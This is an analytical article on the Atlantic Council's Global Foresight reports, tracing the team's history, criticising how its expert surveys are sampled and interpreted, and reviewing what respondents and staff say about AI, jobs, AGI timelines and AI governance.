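# The Atlantic Council's Global Foresight reports and what their expert surveys say about AI

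## The foresight team and its reports before the annual survey

Global Foresight is a yearly report on how the world might change over the coming decade. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on foreign and security policy, publishes it through its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. Since the second edition, the report has centered on a survey in which geostrategists and foresight practitioners say what they expect in war, alliances, climate, technology and other areas ten years ahead. Only a handful of the questions concern artificial intelligence (AI). The survey began in 2022, but the team behind it has existed since at least 2011. Before the survey, the team's main reports were long essays by one or two authors, in a tradition that came out of US intelligence.

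The Atlantic Council is nonpartisan, but its *Announcement to advance Scowcroft's legacy as a national security strategist* (2021) describes its work as galvanizing US leadership in partnership with allies. The center is named after Brent Scowcroft, an Air Force general who served twice as national security advisor and later chaired the Council. The Council relaunched its international security program under his name in 2012. Global Foresight appears among the Council's Strategy Papers. Under the Council's policy on intellectual independence, each paper's authors are solely responsible for its conclusions.

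### How strategic foresight works

Strategic foresight is the practice of mapping trends and uncertainties to prepare for several possible futures rather than predict one. A trend is a change already under way whose direction is fairly clear, such as China's aging. In *Global risks 2035*, Burrows (2016) expected China's working-age population to fall sharply by the early to mid 2020s, followed by rising pension and health costs. An uncertainty is a question that the trends leave open, such as whether China can become an innovative economy without political reform. Analysts build scenarios by answering these questions in different ways and describing the world that would follow from each set of answers. A government can then test its plans against each scenario, including those it thinks unlikely.

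The Atlantic Council has been inconsistent about how far this work counts as forecasting. In the introduction to *Global Foresight 2036*, Peter Engelke, the Council's senior fellow for foresight, wrote that the discipline treats the future as impossible to predict. Yet *Global Foresight 2025* is subtitled "The authoritative forecast for the decade ahead." In practice, the team names a base case and calls some outcomes more likely than others, so it is fair to check those judgments later.

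### One team, four names

The Atlantic Council's pages date most of the team's name changes only to within a few years. The Strategic Foresight Initiative was active by October 3, 2011, when, according to the Council, it held a day-long workshop on global trends and US strategy with the New America Foundation. Banning Garrett was then the initiative's director. In early 2012 it ran workshops on urbanization and pandemics with the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the US intelligence community's center for long-range analysis, to inform the NIC's report *Global Trends 2030*. By September 2013 the initiative was part of the Scowcroft Center and Garrett had become a senior fellow. By June 2014 Mathew Burrows, who had drafted the NIC's report, was running the initiative.

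The team's next name was the Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative (FSR). Burrows still used the old name in September 2016, and the new one was in use by April 2021, as the Atlantic Council's *Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative in the News* shows. The Council's undated release on Burrows's appointment now also uses the name FSR, although pages from 2013 to 2016 do not.

On August 6, 2021, the Council merged its foresight and strategy teams into the Scowcroft Strategy Initiative, with Matthew Kroenig as director and Burrows as director for foresight. The Council still used that name in January 2024, but by February 2025 it was using the name GeoStrategy Initiative. It appears to have renamed the initiative, since the old initiative's page now carries the new one's description. The Atlantic Council's *About the program* lists Global Foresight among the core tasks.

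### Burrows, Engelke and the survey's other authors

Burrows spent 28 years in the State Department and the CIA, the last ten of them at the National Intelligence Council (NIC). He set up a long-range analysis unit there in 2005 and became counselor, the NIC's third-ranking post, in 2007. The NIC has published *Global Trends* every four years since 1997 to give each incoming administration a view of the next two decades or so. Burrows was the principal drafter of the 2004, 2008 and 2012 editions.

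Before work began on the 2012 edition, the NIC asked two outside academics, Steve Weber and Eli Ratner, to evaluate the previous four. Weber and Ratner thought the drafters had picked the right drivers of change but misjudged its speed. Burrows gave the example of the 2008 edition, in which the drafters predicted a multipolar world but expected it later than it came. He added that the drafters had trouble judging how strong ideological challenges to the West would be, and that the 2012 edition was too hopeful about the aftermath of the Arab Spring.

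Burrows retired from government in 2013 and moved to the Council, where he was still director of foresight in April 2022. He has since joined the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, where he is counselor and leads the Strategic Foresight Hub, according to the center's *Mathew Burrows* profile.

Engelke, a historian by training who has worked on climate, cities and technology, wrote part of the annual series' first edition and has introduced the series to readers from the start. He also co-wrote the survey reports *Welcome to 2034*, *Welcome to 2035* and *Welcome to 2036* with Mary Kate Aylward, Uri Friedman and Paul Kielstra.

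### Global Risks 2035: the report of 2016

Burrows's main work at the Council before the annual series was *Global Risks 2035*, published in September 2016. It used the method of *Global Trends* and some material from the Atlantic Council's *Global System on the Brink* (2016), a joint study he had edited with Alexander Dynkin of Moscow's Primakov Institute. *Global Risks 2035* argued that the post-Cold War order had broken down and that war between major states, close to unthinkable in 2012, had become a real risk.

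Burrows set out three scenarios:

- **Fragmented World**, the base case, continued the trends of 2016 in a straight line. Globalization slows without dying, borders harden, and the great powers still cooperate on a few things such as climate change.
- **New Cold War** was the worst case. China, Russia and their partners face the United States, Europe and Japan, with cyberspace as a main battleground and some chance of escalation to nuclear war. Burrows listed possible triggers, among them high US tariffs on Chinese goods and an American break with NATO partners.
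- **Strange Bedfellows** had rival states joining forces against terrorists and criminals armed with cyber and biological weapons. State laboratories end up with a monopoly on the dangerous technologies.

He expected two further trends, aging and the growth of cities, to color all three.

The 2016 report presented AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Burrows grouped it with robotics, 3D printing and automation, and expected these technologies to disrupt skilled as well as unskilled work. He expected the gains to go to the owners of new firms and a few highly skilled staff. He thought that, for the foreseeable future, machines would displace workers faster than those workers could retrain.

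Burrows laid out both sides of the dispute over whether the economy as a whole would gain from the new technologies. The economist Robert Gordon argued that none of them could match electricity, sanitation or the motor vehicle, and noted that US productivity had grown 1.59 percent a year over the previous forty years, against 2.39 percent over the previous eighty. Optimists such as Bill Gates replied that innovations take time to spread, so one should wait at least five to seven years before ruling out the gains. Burrows did not resolve the dispute, but his "hunch" was that information technology and automation would become the centerpiece of technological change up to 2035.

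In his chapter on world order, Burrows used the governance scholar Stewart Patrick's list of four technologies in urgent need of international rules: geoengineering, drones, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. AI is not on the list, though a reader today would expect it to be. Burrows named the same four in his checklist for the next US administration, as technologies that could become national security threats.

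He was cautious about China. He acknowledged critics' doubts that a country with rote schooling and tightening political control could become a top-tier technological power. But the Western scientists his NIC team had surveyed in 2012 expected China to lead in several fields, if not overall, and he thought this was still the common view of where China would be in 2035.

### The update of 2019

Three years later, the focus had shifted from AI's effect on the labor market to its role in the rivalry between the United States and China. Burrows (2019), in *Global risks 2035 update*, wrote that the American lead in innovation had seemed assured only five years earlier. Now many experts thought China was ahead in AI-based facial recognition and had an advantage in the large stores of data that AI needs. Some American experts also feared that the close ties between China's civilian research and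 its military could speed up the military use of AI and robotics. Many Chinese, however, thought their country was decades from catching up. Burrows judged it too soon to name a winner.

He was more worried about the race's effect on other countries. If each side walled off its technology sector, the world might split into separate internets and 5G mobile network standards, and other countries would have to choose between them. The update still discussed the worry about jobs, with an estimate that up to 375 million workers worldwide might have to change occupation, but this was no longer its main topic.

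The scenarios changed to match. In *A New Bipolarity*, the world splits into two economic spheres, one around China and one around the United States and Europe, and each arms against the other. Burrows thought this was already starting to happen. In *World Restored*, slow growth and popular unrest push governments back to open trade, while China finds that it cannot speed up innovation while suppressing freedoms. In *A Descent into Chaos*, a deep economic reversal in China spreads to its trading partners, and war breaks out in the Middle East after the United States withdraws.

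### What has held up by 2026

The forecasts have held up better in their broad direction than in their details. In 2016, one big trade agreement, with Pacific countries, still needed the approval of the US Congress, and another, across the Atlantic, was still under negotiation. Burrows correctly predicted that both would fail or shrink. He was wrong to expect a soft Brexit with British access to the single market. Nothing like Strange Bedfellows has happened.

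Some of the triggers Burrows named for a new cold war have appeared. *Global Foresight 2036* describes trade chaos after President Trump's tariffs and a standoff over Greenland between the United States and Denmark, both NATO members. It is less clear that the two closed camps have formed. Around nine in ten respondents to that edition's survey expect the United States and China to be competing for supremacy in 2036, but this figure combines those who foresee two blocs with those who foresee many centers of power, and Burrows's scenarios depend on that difference. The survey answers are opinions about 2036, so they can show which of his ideas experts now share, but not that he was right.

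Burrows's economic expectations were less accurate for the United States than for China. In 2016 he thought it increasingly likely that US growth would average about 1.5 percent a year, and in 2019 he put it at 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, two of the Council's economic analysts, point out in the 2036 edition that the US economy grew by 2.8 percent in 2024. His expectations for China are harder to judge. He had wondered whether it could sustain even 5 percent growth once its population was aging fast. Its official figure for 2024 was 5 percent, but some experts doubt such numbers and put growth in 2025 as low as 2.5 percent. A long property slump has weakened China but has not caused the collapse described in the 2019 scenario.

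His caution about technology looks sound. In the late 2025 survey, 47 percent of respondents expect the United States to lead in technological innovation in 2036, and 44 percent expect China to. Since they split almost evenly, they evidently no longer doubt that China can innovate under its present system. Lipsky and Yin still see the United States ahead in AI, where it attracts the vast majority of the world's investment. The Council now takes the rivalry as a premise in its work, as in a September 2026 paper by Conrad Tucker and Engelke listed in its *GeoStrategy Initiative Analysis and Events*.

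The hunch about information technology was a good one, which makes it more striking that AI was missing from the 2016 list of technologies in need of rules. His warning about jobs is the hardest to judge because he didn't say how many would be lost or by when.

### The first Global Foresight

The annual series began online in December 2021, and a PDF version followed in April 2022. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2022* (2022) had no survey and relied on the judgment of its four authors. Burrows and Anca Agachi described ten trends, from vaccines to deglobalization, and used them to build three scenarios for 2030: a second cold war "with a twist," a world transformed by climate shocks, and a democratic renaissance. Burrows and Robert Manning chose twelve risks and opportunities for the coming year and estimated how likely each was.

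Engelke contributed six "snow leopards," his term for little-noticed developments that could have large effects. These first six included lab-grown meat and cities as leaders on climate. A columnist in The Japan Times' *2022 tipping point* (2022) explained that, unlike the better-known "black swan," a snow leopard need not be a single event, and anyone who looks for it will find plenty of information beforehand.

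The next edition was the first to include the survey, and the number of respondents has risen every year since. The latest round covered 72 countries, the most so far.

| Edition | Survey carried out | Respondents | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2022 | No survey | – | – |
| Global Foresight 2023 | Fall 2022 | 167 | 30 |
| Global Foresight 2024 | November 2023 | Nearly 300 | Fewer than 72 |
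| Global Foresight 2025 | Late November to early December 2024 | 357 | Fewer than 72 |
| Global Foresight 2036 | November and December 2025 | 447 | 72 |

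## How the survey and the rest of the report are made

The pool of respondents has grown, but the Atlantic Council still recruits them from the geostrategists and foresight practitioners in its own network. Those who choose to take part fill in a questionnaire late in the year. The Atlantic Council says the latest round ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025. After each survey, a small writing team picks the ten biggest findings, staff experts comment on them, and the results go online in January or February.

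### From questionnaire to findings

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2023* (2023) contains the full questionnaire from the first round. Many questions were statements about 2033, with five possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and "don't know" in the middle. For others, respondents chose one item from a list or ticked as many as they liked. A few questions asked for the name of a country or for a number, such as how many pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 would occur over the decade, but none asked for a probability. Respondents could skip questions, and between 133 and 151 of the 167 participants answered each one.

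The writing team then breaks the answers down by citizenship, employer, age and sex. Some of these groups are very small. In the 2023 edition, 88 percent of government employees expected China to use force against Taiwan, but the survey included only about 27 government employees. A year later, Aylward and colleagues called it "startling" that 30 percent of Latin American respondents, about ten people, expected the United States to break up.

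The team also compares answers across questions. In the 2036 edition, 70 percent of those who expect the United States to be the leading military power also expect it to keep its alliances, compared with 49 percent of those who expect another power to lead. Aylward and colleagues take this as evidence of a link between military leadership and alliances. The difference may only show that people who are optimistic about American power in one respect tend to be optimistic in others.

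A survey's timing also affects its results, since people answer with the week's news in mind. The survey for the 2024 edition took place during the war in Gaza, and the one for the 2025 edition just after a US presidential election. In the 2036 edition, 34 percent of respondents named cryptocurrency as the asset likely to make the biggest inroads into the dollar's dominance, but the writing team acknowledges that Bitcoin's price fell steeply after the survey closed.

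The staff experts are free to disagree with the respondents, and some do so bluntly. In the 2036 survey, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the top economic power within ten years. Lipsky and Yin, the Council economists, replied that the respondents "are very likely wrong on this one." The US economy was $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024, and at 2025 growth rates China would not catch up until 2041. They added that Bloomberg Economics had moved its own estimate of that date from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s. Markus Garlauskas, who runs the Council's Indo-Pacific Security Initiative, noticed that only one respondent had named the Korean peninsula as the likely starting point of a world war, and thought the group was underestimating that danger. These comments are often more useful than the percentages because they include reasons.

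### Who answers

The latest survey had 447 respondents, 231 of them US citizens, the Atlantic Council reports. Canada has 19 respondents, the United Kingdom 16, Colombia 11 and India four. Japan and Taiwan have two each, and China has one. Russia and South Korea have none, although the survey deals at length with the futures of both regions. Thirty-three of the 72 countries represented have a single respondent. About three-quarters of all respondents are men, and a similar share are over 50.

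The share of Americans has fallen from 60 percent in the first survey. Men still make up about three-quarters of respondents, as they did then, although the team promised to try to correct the imbalance. Respondents are also older than in the first survey, when only about 60 percent were over 50.

The mix of respondents affects the results because the groups disagree. In the 2036 survey, 76 percent of respondents from the Global South expect China to be the top economic power, compared with 54 percent of everyone else. The overall figure is 58 percent because only 18 percent of respondents came from the Global South. If half had come from there, the same opinions would have produced 65 percent. The balance of men and women probably matters too, since one of the ten main findings in the 2025 edition was that women were more pessimistic than men about the world's future.

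A larger sample would not fix this. In a random sample, people are chosen by chance, so a statistician can estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole group. That requires a list of the whole group, and there is no list of the world's geostrategists. Here, people hear about the survey through the Council's contacts, and those who are interested reply. In *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*, an article for the news site IFLScience, the science writer James Felton called the group self-selecting and warned of biases in who chooses to answer such a survey. The percentages describe the 447 people who replied, but they are weak evidence of what foreign-policy experts in general believe.

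### Why a share is not a probability

Even with a perfect sample of experts, 40 percent of respondents expecting a world war would not mean that the chance of one is 40 percent. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below some threshold. Suppose people say yes whenever they think an event more likely than not. If every respondent put the chance of a world war at 45 percent, nobody would say yes, but if they all raised it to 55 percent, everybody would.

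By the same reasoning, if 40 percent of respondents say yes, the average estimate across all respondents could be anywhere from about 20 to about 70 percent. It is about 20 percent if those who said yes put the chance of war barely above 50 percent and the rest think war impossible, and about 70 percent if those who said yes are certain of war and the rest put the chance just below 50 percent.

In the 2025 edition, Aylward and colleagues wrote that their 40 percent "tracks with" the worries of other experts, and cited the historian Philip Zelikow, who had put the probability of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 percent. The two figures are compatible, but Zelikow's is his own estimate of a probability, while the survey's is a share of respondents.

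The reports sometimes treat the share of respondents who expect an event as the probability of that event. The 2023 edition described the 88 percent of government employees who expected a Chinese attack on Taiwan as "near certainty." The 2036 edition reported that 70 percent of all respondents expected one, up from 65 percent a year earlier and 50 percent the year before that, and took this as a sign that an attack was becoming more likely. That comparison leaves out the first survey, in which the share was also 70 percent, so over all four rounds the share fell and then returned to where it began.

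### How big a change has to be

Some movement from year to year is only chance, because each round catches different people. Pollsters use a standard formula for how large a change chance alone could plausibly produce. If a share is p₁ among n₁ people in one year and p₂ among n₂ people in another, the approximate 95 percent margin for the change is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

If nothing had changed, a difference larger than this margin would turn up only about one time in twenty. The formula assumes two separate random samples. The Global Foresight samples are not random, and some people may have answered in more than one year, so the margin is best treated as a minimum test. A change smaller than the margin deserves little attention, and a larger one still needs an explanation, which may lie in how the survey was done rather than in events in the world.

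The rise from 65 to 70 percent in the share of respondents expecting an attack on Taiwan fails this test, because the margin is about 6.5 points. The formula also works for comparing two groups within one survey. The 2036 edition reports that people from the Global South are more likely than others to expect a world war, by 48 percent to 40. The smaller group has only about 80 people, which makes the margin 12 points, so the gap could easily be chance. People from the Global South are also more likely to expect a breakup of the United States, by 22 percent to 10, and that gap just passes the test.

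### The fall in expectations of nuclear use

In every edition of the survey, the team has asked respondents who, if anyone, will use a nuclear weapon within ten years. The share expecting some use rose for three editions and then fell sharply.

| Edition | Expect nuclear use | Change in points | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2023 | 31% | – | – |
| Global Foresight 2024 | 37% | +6 | 9.3 |
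| Global Foresight 2025 | 48% | +11 | 7.6 |
| Global Foresight 2036 | 22% | −26 | 6.5 |

For the last row, 0.48 × 0.52 / 357 is about 0.00070 and 0.22 × 0.78 / 447 is about 0.00038. The square root of their sum, 0.00108, is 0.033, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.065, or 6.5 points. The 26-point fall is four times that. The smaller share of Americans can't explain the fall either. It dropped by about three points between the two rounds, so even if every American expected nuclear use and nobody else did, the total would have fallen by only about three points.

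When a result jumps this much, it makes sense to compare the questionnaires before looking for causes in the news. Changes in the answer options have already distorted this series once. In the first survey, respondents could choose from seven named countries or "other state or a non-state actor." The team added terrorist groups as a separate option in the next survey, and 20 percent chose it, making it the most popular answer, ahead of Russia and North Korea. Aylward and colleagues compared that figure with 3 percent for the old catch-all, although the 2023 edition's chart shows 5 percent, and acknowledged that the new option might explain some of the difference.

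The "don't know" answers also complicate comparisons between editions. In the first survey, 11 percent said they did not know and 58 percent expected no nuclear use, which leaves the 31 percent in the table. In the two latest editions, the shares for use and no use add up to 100, so the team either removed the "don't know" option or left those answers out of the count. Leaving them out of the first survey too would raise 31 percent to 35, and most of the apparent rise to 37 would disappear.

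The change between the last two rounds is harder to explain. The Council says respondents now think particular actors are less likely to use the weapons, which mostly restates the result. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who commented on it, suggested that people may worry less about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. But the shares naming North Korea, terrorist groups and Israel all fell by nearly 60 percent, more steeply than Russia's, and the war in Ukraine hardly explains that. Only the share naming the United States rose noticeably, from 5 to 8 percent.

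Such an even fall looks more like a change in the question. The 2036 edition gives many of its figures for individual actors as shares of the people who expect nuclear use, which would fit a two-step question, first about whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon and then about who. People may well be less ready to say yes to a plain question than to tick names on a list. But the figures on which countries will acquire nuclear weapons come in the same form, and the share expecting at least one new nuclear power barely moved, from 88 to 85 percent, which is evidence against this explanation. While the cause remains unclear, the drop from 48 to 22 percent is poor evidence that experts have become less worried about nuclear war.

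### Snow leopards, scenarios and risk lists

Small groups of named authors write the rest of each report. The Council's younger staff now choose the six snow leopards, on the theory that they will notice things their older colleagues miss. Each snow leopard is a signed essay of a page or two with sources. In the 2036 edition, an assistant director for events wrote about devices that might read thoughts, and a former British national security official wrote about technology companies that enter wars on their own initiative. Other essays cover kelp forests and migrants who return home to start businesses, and one is about AI. The authors give no odds or deadlines, so the snow leopards can't be scored as forecasts.

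The 2025 edition also had three scenarios, by Engelke, the writer Greg Lindsay and the forecaster Paul Saffo. In one, China has overtaken the United States as the dominant power. In another, the present international order has survived with difficulty. In the third, "Climate of fear," climate change has driven hundreds of millions of people abroad. All three are stories set in 2035, with footnotes to present-day evidence. In "Climate of fear," for example, India has fortified its borders with Bangladesh and Myanmar, and the Atlantic Council supports this with news reports from 2024 about fences and closures already under way. The footnotes are evidence for where each story starts but not that events will continue in that direction, and the authors don't claim that they will.

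The lists of risks and opportunities for the coming year, which began with the first edition, were much closer to ordinary forecasting, and readers could check them sooner than any other part of the report. For 2023, the Council's sixteen senior directors chose 23 risks and opportunities, including a Ukrainian defeat and a doubling of global funding for climate change. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2024* (2024) had another list, and both gave an estimate of how likely each event was. The Council has since dropped the lists; the 2025 edition had the scenarios instead, and the 2036 edition has a set of interviews about AI.

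In the 2023 list, for example, Kroenig, who is also the editor-in-chief of the series, thought it highly likely that Iran would become a nuclear-weapons state that year. It did not, and early in 2025 Aylward and colleagues still described Iran as a "threshold" state, one that could build a bomb but had not done so. Most respondents who foresee new nuclear powers still expect Iran to be one of them. The 2023 edition treated Kroenig's forecast as an early date for the event the survey asked about, which was Iran actually having the weapons. He could claim to have been nearly right if a country counted as a de facto nuclear power once it could build a bomb within weeks. One miss is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since someone who rates twenty events at 80 percent should expect about four of them not to happen. Judging the lists fairly would require scoring all of them together.

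### Prediction or provocation

Engelke would probably say that such a score doesn't measure what the series is for. In his introduction to the 2036 edition, he wrote that provocation is basic to foresight and that the central purpose of the series is "to provoke deeper thinking about what the future might hold."

Some of the staff comments fit this account. Garlauskas called the growing expectation of an attack on Taiwan "reassuring" because a stronger sense of threat might push Taiwan and the United States to prepare. Kroenig hoped that the United States would prove the respondents wrong about nuclear use by strengthening its deterrent. Both treat the survey results as warnings, and if people prevent an event by heeding the warning, the forecast will look wrong.

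However, the Atlantic Council called the 2025 edition an "authoritative forecast," a label it had also used the year before, and the writing team regularly calls the respondents "forecasters." Engelke's defense works for the snow leopards and the scenarios, which give no probabilities. It is much less convincing for the survey, in which the team puts exact percentages on dated events and reports each year's rise or fall as news. If the percentages are meant only to provoke, a five-point rise shouldn't count as a sign that war is more likely.

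A few of the survey's questions already have answers. In late 2024, somewhat more than a third of respondents expected a direct war between Israel and Iran by 2035, and the two countries went to war the following summer.

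## What the reports say about AI

AI is a small part of the survey. One of the ten main findings in the 2036 edition is about AI, and one finding in the 2024 edition covers both AI and social media. The 2025 edition mentions AI in one sentence of the introduction to its findings, and the 2023 edition mentions it in a finding about the dangers facing democracies. Respondents have predicted whether human-level AI will exist and whether AI will do the world more good than harm. They have also picked the biggest threat to global prosperity from a list that includes job losses from technology.

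### Human-level AI

In the fall of 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, the survey team asked respondents whether they agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2033. The team described AGI as "computers and machines exhibiting human-like intelligence and creativity." According to the Atlantic Council's appendix, 15 percent strongly agreed, 43 percent somewhat agreed, 31 percent disagreed, and 11 percent did not know.

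The main text says only that between 57 and 68 percent of respondents expected each of three technologies by 2033. The 57 percent figure must be for AGI. The appendix splits it into 15 and 43 percent, which add up to 58 because of rounding. These are 21 and 60 of the 141 people who answered, or 57 percent in total. The other two technologies were quantum computers that beat ordinary ones at everyday work (62 percent) and fully self-driving cars on the roads of at least one country (68 percent).

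Three years later, 58 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2036. This time the Atlantic Council defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task."

The two shares are nearly the same, at 57 and 58 percent, but expectations may have risen in the three years between them. The second definition is much stricter, since a machine could show human-like intelligence and creativity and still fail at many tasks that people manage. If expectations had stayed the same, the stricter wording should have lowered the share. The size of any rise is unclear because the deadline and the respondents also changed. Excluding "don't know" answers would also raise the first figure to about 65 percent.

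Even the stricter definition doesn't specify which humans the machine has to match, and recent estimates depend heavily on that. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. Judging by its name, "Minimal AGI" is a modest standard. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil set a higher bar and saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and outdo every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

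Legg would presumably agree with the 58 percent. Erdil might too if "human beings" means ordinary people, but a median of 2040 implies a less than 50 percent chance of full automation by 2036. The survey figure is a share of respondents, and by the reasoning in the previous section it is consistent with an average estimate anywhere from about 29 to 79 percent.

### Good or bad for global affairs

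Since the 2024 edition, respondents have also said whether AI's effect on global affairs over the next ten years will be positive or negative on balance. The margins below come from the formula for year-to-year changes.

| Edition | Positive | Change (margin) | Negative | Change (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2024 | 51% | – | 38% | – |
| Global Foresight 2025 | 58% | +7 (7.7) | 29% | −9 (7.3) |
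| Global Foresight 2036 | 56% | −2 (6.9) | 32% | +3 (6.4) |

Only the fall in negative answers between the first two rounds is larger than its margin of error. The other three changes, including the latest shifts, are not, and the latest shifts are well within theirs. The Atlantic Council still put mounting concerns about AI in the headline of its finding, and noted that the gap between positive and negative answers had narrowed from 29 points to 24. The margin of error for a change in that gap is about 12 points, which is larger than for either figure alone because a respondent who switches sides changes both figures. Negative answers are still less common than in the 2024 edition.

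The Council describes the respondents as substantially more optimistic than the US public, citing an April 2025 Pew Research Center study but giving no figure from it. In the web version, Aylward and colleagues wrote only that respondents were "generally" more optimistic. They did not explain the difference in optimism, which could have many causes because the respondents are far from representative of the US public.

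In the 2024 edition, Aylward and colleagues found that younger respondents were much more pessimistic about AI. Among respondents under fifty, 52 percent expected AI to have bad effects and 39 percent expected good ones, compared with 33 percent and 56 percent among those over fifty. The younger group had only about 95 people, but the 19-point difference in negative answers is well above the 12-point margin of error. If the survey had included as many people under fifty as over, the overall result would have been roughly 48 percent positive and 43 percent negative.

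Aylward and colleagues said the data could not explain the difference and offered two guesses. Digital natives might be better at seeing the dangers of new technology, or younger people might worry more about automation because they hold more junior jobs. The first guess fits poorly with the ages in the survey, since more than two-thirds of the younger group were between 36 and 50.

Men were more positive than women. Among men, 53 percent expected good effects and 36 percent bad ones, while women split evenly at 44 percent each. If women made up about a quarter of respondents, as in other rounds, the difference between men and women could be due to chance. Respondents in the private sector were also much more positive than the rest. Every other employer group with enough replies to analyze was either evenly split or negative.

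The same people were far more pessimistic about social media, which 81 percent expected to have a negative effect. In the 2036 edition, the Council suggested that opinion on AI could also turn negative, since people had been hopeful about social media too fifteen or twenty years earlier.

### Jobs and rules

The clearest change in the AI results concerns work, which was also Burrows's main worry about the technology in 2016. In the 2036 survey, 14 percent of respondents named job losses and economic disruption from technology such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity over the next decade, up from 6 percent a year earlier. The margin of error for that change is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point rise.

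Still, the rise may overstate how much worry about AI has grown. Each respondent could name only one threat, so when one threat's share falls, others must rise. Climate change fell to 17 percent, about half its share in each of the previous two surveys, and protectionism fell from 14 to 5 percent. Someone who had always ranked job losses second to climate change, and who now worries less about climate change, would choose job losses without being more worried about them. The job-loss option also covers technology in general, with AI as the example.

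Thirty-two percent of respondents expect AI to do more harm than good, and 14 percent named job losses as the main threat to prosperity. Even if everyone in the second group is also in the first, at least 18 percent expect AI to do net harm but see something other than job losses as the main threat.

Respondents have become somewhat more hopeful about international cooperation on technology governance. In the latest survey, 20 percent expected cooperation to grow most in this area, up from about 14 percent in the 2024 edition. The increase is barely larger than its 5.5-point margin of error, and it came as the share choosing climate change, the most popular answer in 2024, fell from 49 to 19 percent. In the 2024 edition, 24 percent of respondents under fifty chose technology governance, compared with 9 percent of those over fifty, even though the younger group was more afraid of AI.

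### Missing questions on catastrophe

The findings from the four surveys include no figure for the chance that people lose control of AI systems, that attackers use AI to kill on a large scale, or that AI causes a global catastrophe. In the 2024 edition, Aylward and colleagues did mention a year of speculation about chatbots turning into a "superintelligent force beyond human control," and then reported how many respondents expected AI to be good or bad overall.

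That is a poor substitute, because someone who sees a 90 percent chance that AI brings large benefits and a 10 percent chance that it brings disaster could reasonably answer "somewhat positive," and so could someone who thinks disaster impossible. The negative answers are just as hard to interpret, since they could reflect fear of unemployment, disinformation, autonomous weapons or a machine takeover.

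The survey team has asked far more specific questions about other dangers than about AI, including which countries will acquire nuclear weapons, who will use them, where a world war might start and how many pandemics to expect. In the first survey, respondents could also name the biggest global risks that get too little attention. The Atlantic Council reported that 10 percent mentioned nuclear proliferation or a war with weapons of mass destruction, but gave no figure for AI.

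### Snow leopards and scenarios

The other parts of the reports cover particular harms in more detail. One of the six snow leopards in the 2023 edition was the tightening regulation of algorithms. Another, on the labor movement among people who work through online platforms, cited a strike by Uber drivers in Britain who wanted, among other things, to know how the company's algorithms used their data.

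In the 2036 edition, Dominique Ramsawak, who works on communications at the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, wrote about how AI can make some cultures less visible. Companies train AI mostly on material from North America and Western Europe, much of it in English. A culture that passes on its knowledge through speech, music and ritual leaves few digital traces, so a model may omit it or reduce it to a stereotype. Ramsawak's example is AI-generated media about the Caribbean, which tends to show beaches, rum and steelpan but leaves out the region's many languages and ethnic histories.

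Ramsawak ends the essay by asking whether a culture can survive if it is missing from the data, which goes further than the evidence. A chatbot's poor description of Trinidad doesn't stop people there from telling stories or playing music. Ramsawak makes a stronger claim that if AI becomes the main way people learn about cultures, outsiders will define the smaller ones, perhaps even for their own members. The proposed remedies include more varied training data, ways to measure cultural harm, and pressure from small island states at the United Nations.

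The same edition also includes an essay on mind-reading devices, which describes how researchers have used a language model to turn brain scans into running text that captures, with varying precision, what a person is thinking. Earlier versions needed most of a day in a scanner to learn one person's brain activity, but by 2025 researchers had cut this to an hour.

The Atlantic Council's 2025 scenarios contain the most detailed account of an AI disaster, in the scenario where the present international order survives. In 2029, a doomsday cult uses AI and synthetic biology to make a deadlier, more contagious smallpox. National intelligence services and Interpol stop its release at the last minute. The shock leads even the United States, China and Russia to cooperate, and they help create an agency for AI and biology modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members include governments,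 technology companies and scientific organizations.

The sources behind this story are better on biology than on AI. They include articles from 2018 to 2021 on smallpox, bioterrorism and engineered germs, and a Johns Hopkins University page on AI and biology. The footnote for the new agency cites an article about the trade and alliances of the Gulf states, evidently by mistake. The story also skips the hardest part, which is explaining what AI adds to the cult's abilities and how an agency designed to inspect uranium and reactors would work for software that people can copy.

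In "Climate of fear," AI appears mainly as a heavy user of electricity. Technology companies have made their models more efficient, but people use AI so widely that it still pushes up energy demand, and some companies have moved into nuclear power as a result. The third scenario, in which China leads the world in technology and every other kind of power, doesn't mention AI.

### Five experts and some chatbots

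For the 2036 edition, the Council filmed interviews with five of its own technology experts and published the highlights as text. They disagreed on several points. Graham Brookie, the vice president for technology programs, thought AGI "highly likely," but said this would not necessarily mean rule by killer robots. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, senior director of the same programs, doubted that more data and computing power would necessarily produce "true artificial thinking," and thought it might be impossible. Trey Herr, a cybersecurity specialist, compared AI to the arrival of the personal computer. Trisha Ray, who studies technology and geopolitics, saw AI as a continuation of the digital revolution that had not yet changed society as industrialization did.

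Most of the risks they raised were economic or political. Herr expected the AI market's bubble to burst, causing serious losses for some people but freeing talent and computing power for new uses. DeBlanc-Knowles thought a series of accidents could destroy public trust and reduce investment. Ray expected more countries to build "sovereign AI" under their own laws and values, though none could make every component at home. Emerson Brooking, who works on disinformation, worried that the best systems might become so expensive that only a few people could use them. He also feared that people would let machines think for them, and that machines trained on the past would narrow people's idea of what is possible.

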